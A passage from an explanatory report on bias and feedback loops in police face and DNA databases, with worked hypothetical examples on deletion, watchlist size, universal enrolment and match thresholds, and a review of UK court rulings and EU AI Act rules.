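| Innocent people stopped, total | 700 | 950 | 725 |

Random stops affect more innocent people in total than targeted stops do, but only a third as many in group A. Under targeted stops, innocent people in group A are stopped at 16 times the rate of those in group B. The mixed strategy barely changes the total or the disparity, so its main justification has to be what the police learn from it. That justification is easier to defend for patrols than for searches, because officers sent to a random street don't have to stop anyone.

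### When nobody can be checked at random

Several recent proposals try to do without random checks. *Performative Prediction with Selective Labels* (Valdrighi, Valera and Raimundo, 2026) proves that a model retrained only on the people it selected can end up as far as possible from the model that complete data would produce, even if nobody changes their behaviour in response. The paper proposes giving each unchecked person a range for their chance of the outcome, such as 10 to 20 percent, and training the model for the worst case within those ranges. The possible error shrinks as fewer people go unchecked and as the ranges narrow. In simulated lending, the method did nearly as well as retraining with every outcome known.

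*Long-term Fairness with Selective Labels* (2026) uses a second model to predict the missing outcomes and accounts for the uncertainty in those predictions. In three partly simulated settings, the method performed nearly as well as one with full information. The paper acknowledges that testing a policy on real people while it is still learning may be infeasible when the stakes are high.

These methods suit a bank, which has an application from everyone it turned down, but a police force has no comparable record of an offender who isn't in its gallery.

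### Weighting matches by the chance of enrolment

For a database of people, the equivalent would be to weight each past match by the inverse of the chance that an offence leads to a correct match. In the earlier coverage example, that chance was 0.5 × 0.6 × 0.95 (usable image, coverage and TPIR), or 28.5 percent, for group A and 9.5 percent for group B. Dividing the 285 and 95 matches by these chances gives 1,000 offenders in each group. If detectives also submitted a larger share of the images from one group, the weights would have to include that share too.

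The corrected totals could guide decisions about where to put cameras and which cases to search. In the earlier illustration, patrols and searches followed the previous year's arrests, and group A ended up with all the enforcement. Following correctly weighted arrests would have split enforcement evenly from the first year, because the groups offended equally. The weights still wouldn't identify any of the 905 offenders in group B whom the search missed.

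No published study seems to have weighted face or DNA matches this way. One likely obstacle is that the force would have to measure coverage most precisely where it is lowest. If an auditor estimated group B's coverage at 15 percent instead of 20, the weighted estimate from the 95 matches would be 1,333 offenders, and at 25 percent it would be 800.

The closest method was designed for police registers. *Capture recapture to estimate criminal populations* uses Dutch records of how many times each person came to police attention, and assumes that the counts follow a Poisson distribution. If 600 people appear once and 60 appear twice, this assumption implies an average of about 0.2 contacts per person and about 3,000 others who were never recorded. An offender's chance of being on the register is then 18 percent, which is the probability needed to calculate a weight. The method would underestimate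 the number of hidden offenders if applied to a searchable gallery, because searches make a second contact more likely once people are enrolled.

Better software could estimate coverage more directly by judging whether the person in each probe is enrolled. *Rank-1 Identity Consensus Predicts Gallery Enrollment in 1:N Face Matching* (2026) reports that agreement about the top-ranked identity predicts enrollment better than a score threshold. If 300 of 1,000 searches appeared to be for enrolled people, coverage among the people searched for would be about 30 percent. The experiments used only photographs of Black men, taken in mugshot conditions and sometimes artificially degraded, so the method would need testing on other groups and on real camera stills.

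DNA matching allows something similar without a prediction. Leary and Pease (2003), in *DNA and the Active Criminal Population*, found that 58 percent of crime-scene samples from the police force in England's West Midlands matched someone in the national database, and the figure held steady as the force submitted more samples. This match rate measures coverage per crime, so it gives prolific offenders extra weight. Unmatched samples have no name or ethnicity attached, but they have a location, so a force could compare match rates between neighbourhoods.

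*DNA databases as alternative data sources for criminological research* notes that DNA can link crimes by the same person whether or not the police know who it is. Counting distinct profiles, matched and unmatched, would therefore include unenrolled offenders in the statistics and could make weights unnecessary, though only for crime scenes that the police chose to sample.

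## Changing who is in the database and how it is searched

Weighting records can correct what a police force learns from them, but it does not change whom a search finds or wrongly returns. To change that, the force has to add or remove records, search fewer of them, or change how close a match must be.

A hypothetical city with two groups of 500,000 people illustrates the main effects. Each group has 10,000 offenders who commit one offence apiece. The gallery holds 60,000 people from group A and 20,000 from group B. Cameras capture a usable image of half the offences, the true positive identification rate (TPIR) is 95 percent, and the false match rate is one in a million within a group and one in ten million across groups.

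| | Coverage of offenders, A / B | Offenders identified per 1,000 offences, A / B | Wrong people returned per 1,000 searches, A / B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gallery as it is | 60% / 20% | 285 / 95 | 62 / 26 |
| Delete 25,000 unconvicted people | 54% / 19% | 257 / 90 | 42 / 19 |
| Add 40,000 people from B at random | 60% / 27% | 285 / 127 | 66 / 66 |
| Enrol everyone | 100% / 100% | 475 / 475 | 550 / 550 |

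The deletion row assumes that 20,000 of the deleted people are from group A, 600 of them offenders, and 5,000 are from group B, 100 of them offenders.

### Deleting records

For group A, deletion prevents a third of the wrong matches but also loses a tenth of the correct ones. This trade-off is favorable only because the deleted people seldom offend. If they offended as often as everyone else in the gallery, the police would lose a third of the correct matches too. So the dispute over deletion is largely about how many unconvicted people go on to commit crimes that a search would solve.

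In *S and Marper v United Kingdom* (2008), the British government told the European Court of Human Rights that DNA profiles from people without convictions had later matched thousands of crime-scene samples. The police had kept the fingerprints and DNA of both applicants. S was 11 when police arrested him for attempted robbery, and a court acquitted him. Prosecutors dropped a harassment case against Michael Marper after he and his partner reconciled. The judges accepted that the records helped, but the figures didn't show how many matches had led to convictions, or how many had depended on keeping everybody's data indefinitely. They ruled unanimously that the policy violated the right to private life. In *R (Bridges) -v- CC South Wales & ors* (2020), the Court of Appeal of England and Wales summarised the fault as blanket retention, with no time limits and no distinction between offences.

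The Protection of Freedoms Act 2012 generally requires police in England and Wales to delete the DNA profile and fingerprints of anyone who isn't convicted, though they can keep them for a few years after some serious charges. After more than 1.7 million profiles were deleted, the share of new crime-scene profiles that matched someone in the database stayed at about 60 percent. The deleted profiles had probably helped solve few crimes, although better laboratory methods could have hidden a small drop in matches.

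The Act did not cover photographs. The High Court considered those in *RMC and FJ v Commissioner of Police of the Metropolis* (2012), brought by a woman arrested after a dispute about cycling on a footpath and a boy arrested at the age of 12. Neither was charged. The court ruled that the force's policy of keeping such photographs for at least six years was unlawful, and said the force should have "months, not years" to produce a new one. In November 2026, inspectors were still finding photographs that forces should have deleted.

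One reason for the delay is technical. Each force keeps custody photographs in its own system, often with no automatic link to the outcome of the case, so somebody has to check them by hand, and ministers considered the cost too high. The other reason is that, after a review in 2017, the Home Office chose to let unconvicted people apply for deletion instead of requiring forces to delete the photographs unprompted. Few people know that they can apply. If 10,000 unconvicted people from each of two groups are on file, and 5 percent of one group and 20 percent of the other apply successfully, 9,500 and 8,000 remain. The gallery is then skewed towards the group that applies less often, even though the police treat every application alike.

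*Gaughran v United Kingdom* (2020) extended the European court's reasoning to people with convictions. Police in Northern Ireland had kept Fergus Gaughran's DNA profile, fingerprints and photograph indefinitely after he was convicted of drink-driving. The judges objected that the police kept such records forever, however minor the offence, with no real chance of a review, but they did not set a maximum period.

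The ruling doesn't settle how soon an old record stops being useful. In the Danish DNA study, the men's yearly risk of a new conviction fell only slowly over three years, so police who deleted convicted people's records after two or three years would miss many detections. Deleting them after twenty years would probably miss few, though the Danish data don't cover that long a period. Police who need a photograph for other reasons could also keep it on file but remove it from the face search, which prevents the same wrong matches as deleting it.

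### Shorter lists and more serious offences

A force can also keep its gallery and search only part of it. The best figures on this come from a laboratory test of the Metropolitan Police's live system, cited in *R (Thompson and Carlo) v Commissioner of Police for the Metropolis* (Holgate and Farbey, 2026). At the threshold the force then used, a person who wasn't on the watchlist set off a false alert about once in 6,000 passes when the list had 10,000 names, and once in 60,000 when it had 1,000. False alerts fell in proportion to the size of the list, as the formula predicts. The force's watchlists in 2023 and 2024 had between about 10,000 and 17,000 names.

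Shortening the list means the system can no longer find the people removed from it. This matters less if the force removes people wanted for minor offences first, but that can make the list more skewed. Suppose 6,000 of the 10,000 people on a list belong to group A, and the force keeps only the 1,000 wanted for the most serious offences, 750 of whom belong to group A. A passer-by from group A then has an eighth as many lookalikes on the list as before, and one from group B has a sixteenth as many. The risk of a false alert falls for both groups, but group A now has three times as many names on the list as group B, up from one and a half times.

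English courts have treated the question of who may go on a watchlist mainly as one of police discretion. Ed Bridges challenged South Wales Police after the force used live facial recognition in Cardiff in 2017 and 2018. The Court of Appeal found two basic defects in the rules, which didn't make clear who could be put on a watchlist and set no criteria for where the cameras could go. The force's documents listed suspects, people wanted on a warrant and vulnerable people, which the judges considered objective categories. They also listed "other persons where intelligence is required", which could cover anyone the police were interested in. The force limited its lists to 2,000 images, but the judges pointed out that this didn't govern who was included.

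Bridges also won on equality law. The force had never checked for itself whether the software was biased by race or sex, and the manufacturer wouldn't disclose its training data. The court held that commercial secrecy didn't excuse a public body from its own duty to check for bias. He lost on proportionality because the judges thought a scan deleted almost at once had a negligible effect on him.

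The Metropolitan Police's software matched Shaun Thompson to his brother, who was on the watchlist for breaching bail after allegedly injuring Thompson. The force revised its policy in September 2024, while Thompson's case was under way, and paid him a settlement. Thompson and Silkie Carlo, the director of Big Brother Watch, then challenged the new policy, and the High Court dismissed their claim in April 2026.

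Under the new policy, a list for a crime hotspot can include people suspected of the kinds of offence common there, people suspected of serious crime anywhere, people wanted by the courts, and people under certain court orders. The common offences include theft and drug offences, so the list is not limited to serious offenders. The police can still list vulnerable people and victims of serious crime when specific intelligence suggests they will be near the cameras, so Big Brother Watch's *Facial recognition fight support the appeal* is only partly right to credit the legal action with removing victims and people at risk of harm from the lists.

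The judges held that these rules, together with limits on location and a required proportionality check, left no room for arbitrary choices. The High Court's *Press Summary* (2026) describes the rules as materially different from those in the Bridges case. The court was deciding whether the policy counted as law, not whether it was good.

Holgate and Farbey's reasoning is doubtful where they write that if a watchlist can already locate some people, adding others intrudes no more on innocent passers-by. Adding names doesn't make the scan more intrusive, since the camera reads every face anyway, but false alerts rise in proportion to the number of names, according to the laboratory figures quoted earlier in the same judgment.

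The rules on camera locations also matter for feedback. The force divides London into hexagons about 400 metres across and scores each one on three years of recorded crime, including how serious it was and on how many days it occurred. A hexagon can qualify for cameras if its crime rate, or the rate at which crime is rising, is in the top quarter for the local police command. Tying the cameras to past records protects people from an officer's whim, but it also makes a feedback loop possible. Because the comparison is within each command, however, every part of London has hotspots, and the cameras can't all drift to one district as patrols do in the urn model. The claimants' expert estimated that the rule would allow cameras in 85 percent of the force's area, or 62 percent on a later calculation. The court refused to admit his reports, ruling that the share of London covered had no bearing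 on whether the policy was lawful.

The case barely addressed race. The judges accepted that a policy with a discriminatory effect could fail the legal test, but found that the claimants' barrister had "no more than faintly asserted" the risk. The court therefore didn't examine the ethnic makeup of the lists. Page (2026) argues in *The legality of police live facial recognition policy* that the narrow framing of the challenge left significant questions unanswered. Thompson is seeking to appeal.

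Big Brother Watch wants facial recognition limited to the most serious cases. The EU's AI Act partly does this by generally banning live use by police, with exceptions that include finding suspects in listed crimes with a maximum sentence of at least four years. Asress Gikay, a law lecturer who supports police use of the technology, also favours excluding some categories of offence. His *Response to the UK Government's Consultation on New Legal Framework* (2026) proposes independent approval for certain deployments and graded approval for searches of databases that don't belong to the police, such as passport photographs. He opposes bans and moratoriums, which he says would have prevented more than 900 arrests in one year and ruled out the experience needed to write good rules. Both sides therefore accept some limit by offence but disagree about where to set it.

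### Enrolling everyone

If a database includes everyone, whether someone has been arrested no longer affects whether a search can find them. Stephen Sedley, then a senior English judge, proposed in 2007 that the national DNA database should include all residents and visitors. The legal scholars David Kaye and Michael Smith had made a similar case for the United States in 2003, and James Hazel and three colleagues did so again in *Science* in 2018. Some premises of their argument are stronger than others.

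The argument for a universal database starts from the claim that DNA databases are already close to universal, but in an unfair way. Police hold the profiles of people they have arrested, can reach their relatives through familial searching, and can reach many others through genealogy sites. Hazel and colleagues add that investigators can sometimes obtain genetic data from medical and commercial collections. This is a good reply to people who think the alternative to a universal database is genetic privacy, but a weaker one to people who would also restrict those searches.

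The next premise, that universal enrolment makes coverage equal, holds only if nobody is left out. In practice some people would be missed, most likely recent migrants and others who avoid officials, and an unmatched sample would then point towards them as a group.

Supporters also expect more solved crimes, which is nearly certain, and less offending. They can cite the Danish study as evidence of deterrence, but the men in it were young and already facing charges. Most people who have never been arrested commit few crimes that a DNA match would solve, so enrolling them would deter much less crime per person.

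The judges in *S and Marper* disagreed with a further premise, that a profile reveals almost nothing except identity if the laboratory destroys the sample. They noted that profiles can show family relationships and allow inferences about ethnic origin. In *Gaughran* the court also rejected the argument that storing more data is always justified because it prevents more crime. That argument would justify storing information on the whole population, which the court called excessive. Kuwait passed a law in 2015 requiring DNA from everyone in the country, and its constitutional court struck it down two years later.

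The last premise is that false matches stay manageable. They do with complete DNA profiles, because the chance that two unrelated people share one is far smaller than one in the number of people alive. But crime-scene samples are often incomplete. If one person in a million would fit a partial profile, a search of 6 million people returns about 6 innocent ones, and a search of the UK's population of nearly 70 million returns almost 70. The longer list is less likely to mislead, because it almost certainly includes the offender and detectives would not treat 70 names as an identification, whereas a short list may not include the offender at all. But a universal database would also name every innocent person who had left a cigarette end or a hair at the scene, and the police would have to question some of them.

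Faces are a harder case because cameras produce far more searches and the matches are less certain. In the invented city, enrolling everyone raises the number of wrong people returned in group B from 26 to 550 per 1,000 searches.

Enrolling everyone in the gallery doesn't make enforcement equal, either. If cameras capture 60 percent of the offences in group A's streets and 20 percent of those in group B's, the search identifies three times as many of A's offenders. The group that police search for more often also gets more wrong matches. Suppose police run 1,800 searches for people from group A and 200 for people from group B. With everyone enrolled, about 910 wrong candidates come from A and 190 from B, a ratio of nearly five to one. With the 90/10 gallery of 100,000 people in the earlier example, the same searches gave 164 and 4, or about 43 to one. Universal enrolment therefore divides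 the wrong candidates much more evenly between the groups, but it produces more than six times as many.

### Balancing the gallery and setting thresholds by group

The third row of the table shows a smaller version of the same idea, in which the police add people from the under-represented group until the gallery is balanced. Both groups then have 66 wrong matches per 1,000 searches. The rates become equal almost entirely because group B's rises, and group A's also rises slightly. The new people were chosen at random and few of them are offenders, so B's coverage rises only from 20 to 27 percent. Cutting group A's records to 20,000 instead would equalise wrong matches at the lower level, but if the police deleted at random, A's coverage would also fall to 20 percent.

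Adding people would also be hard to defend in court. The judges in the Bridges case wanted objective reasons for putting each kind of person on a list, and needing more people of a certain kind has nothing to do with the conduct of the person added.

A force could instead keep the same gallery but require a closer match for some groups than for others. In the laboratory's figures for the Police National Database, searches for white men who weren't in the gallery produced a false positive 1.6 percent of the time at a threshold of 0.75. For Black women the rate was 38.5 percent, and it fell to 1.2 percent only at 0.85. Using 0.75 for white men and 0.85 for Black women would make their false positive rates nearly equal. But across the whole test, the software missed 0.5 percent of enrolled people at 0.75 and 2.6 percent at 0.85. If those averages hold for each group, an enrolled Black woman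 would be about five times as likely to be missed as an enrolled white man.

When the software distinguishes faces less well in one group than in another, a force can set a threshold for each group to equalise the rate of either wrong matches or misses, but generally not both. Equal rates of wrong matches seem more important for a live camera that sends officers to stop passers-by, while equal rates of misses seem more important in a search for missing people. Better software reduces both kinds of error, so the Idemia results matter more than any choice of thresholds.

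The system would also have to classify the person in each image by race and sex before searching, and would apply the wrong threshold whenever it misclassified someone. Treating people differently because of their race is direct discrimination under the UK's Equality Act, which generally allows no justification for it, even a good motive.

Engineers can avoid using race labels by adjusting scores for each face. The software first compares a stored photograph with photographs of many strangers. If it tends to score high against all of them, the system requires a higher score before reporting that person as a match. This gives people with easily confused faces more protection from false matches, whatever their group, but the system also misses them more often. The trade-off between the two errors remains, but it no longer depends on anyone's race.

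Raising one threshold for everyone is simpler. The Metropolitan Police raised the threshold for its live system from 0.6 to 0.64 in two steps in 2024. Between January and 10 September, 2.1 percent of alerts were false. Over the rest of the year, none of the 453 alerts was false, where the old rate would have produced nine or ten false ones. The new watchlist policy also started in September, so the threshold may not be the only cause of the drop, and there were 12 false alerts between January and October 2025. The figures don't include wanted people whom the stricter setting missed. Police chiefs also adopted a stricter threshold for the national database, but reversed it when forces complained.

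### The law at the end of 2026

Britain has no statute written specifically for police facial recognition, but on 4 November 2026 the government announced that it would introduce one. The Home Office's *New legal framework for law enforcement use of biometrics* (2026) promises specific powers and obligations for the police and other public bodies. A new independent oversight body will take over the work of existing regulators, monitor compliance and enforce standards. The plan also includes measures to keep the rules for private companies consistent with those for the police. The Home Office's summary of the plan does not mention any duty to count who is in a database.

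William Webster, the current Biometrics and Surveillance Camera Commissioner, welcomed the plan two weeks later. In his *Commissioner's statement on facial recognition consultation response* (2026), he calls for powers of audit and inspection and asks whether the new body will have enough money and expertise to use them. He also asks which rules will be in the Act itself, which will be left to a code of practice, and how the rules will be enforced against shops. He had seen practice differ between forces at recent live deployments. The details should come with the Police Reform Bill, which had not yet reached Parliament when he wrote.

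The existing rules come closer to requiring a count than the summary of the new ones does. Under the Surveillance Camera Code of Practice, as the Court of Appeal quoted it in 2020, operators should regularly assess whether the data behind a facial recognition system is "fit for purpose", have a clear policy on who goes into a reference database, and keep records no longer than necessary. Police must take the code into account, but breaking it isn't an offence in itself. An operator could also comply by checking only that the photographs were sharp and the names correct. The equality duty may require more. If a force has to find out whether its software is biased, it could reasonably have to find out whether its watchlist is too, but the court in the Bridges case considered only the software.

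In the EU, the AI Act bans systems that build or expand facial recognition databases by indiscriminately scraping faces from the internet or security cameras. The ban has applied since 2 February 2025, and the maximum fine is €35 million or 7 percent of a company's worldwide turnover, whichever is higher. The UK has no equivalent, so its regulator has relied on data protection law against Clearview AI. Burt reports that the company argues it doesn't monitor anyone's behaviour. This matters because monitoring people in a country is one way a foreign company comes under that country's data protection rules. The case reached the Court of Appeal in October 2026 (Crane, 2026, *Six members of 11KBW in the Court of Appeal on territorial scope*).

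The ban on scraping protects people who never agreed to be in a police search. But scraped galleries include many people whom the police have never arrested, so a force without access to one depends more on its custody photographs, which are skewed. This isn't a good reason to allow scraping, but it means a privacy rule can give arrests more influence over who is in the database.

Article 15 of the AI Act also covers feedback loops. Developers of high-risk systems that keep learning after they go into use must eliminate, or reduce as far as possible, the risk that biased outputs influence later inputs. The rules for high-risk uses such as police face searches were due to apply from 2 August 2026, but EU lawmakers agreed that year to postpone them to 2 December 2027.

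Article 15 probably won't cover most of the loops described so far. Face-matching software usually doesn't keep learning. In the Bridges case, the manufacturer told the court that it did no further training in its customers' systems. The gallery grows with every arrest while the algorithm stays the same, so a system can have a feedback loop without learning in the Act's sense. Place-based crime prediction does often learn from new records, but Gikay points out that the Act doesn't treat it as high-risk unless it involves profiling individuals. The simulated Oakland and Baltimore systems in which researchers found the loop would therefore also fall outside the rule.

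None of these EU rules requires a police force to measure who is in its gallery. Article 10 requires developers to examine their training and test data for bias, but those are different photographs from the ones in the gallery. Public bodies that use high-risk systems will have to assess which groups are likely to be affected, and a careful force might count its records to do so. The Act's logging rule for remote facial recognition requires that the system be able to record which reference database it searched each time, but it doesn't require a record of who was in that database.
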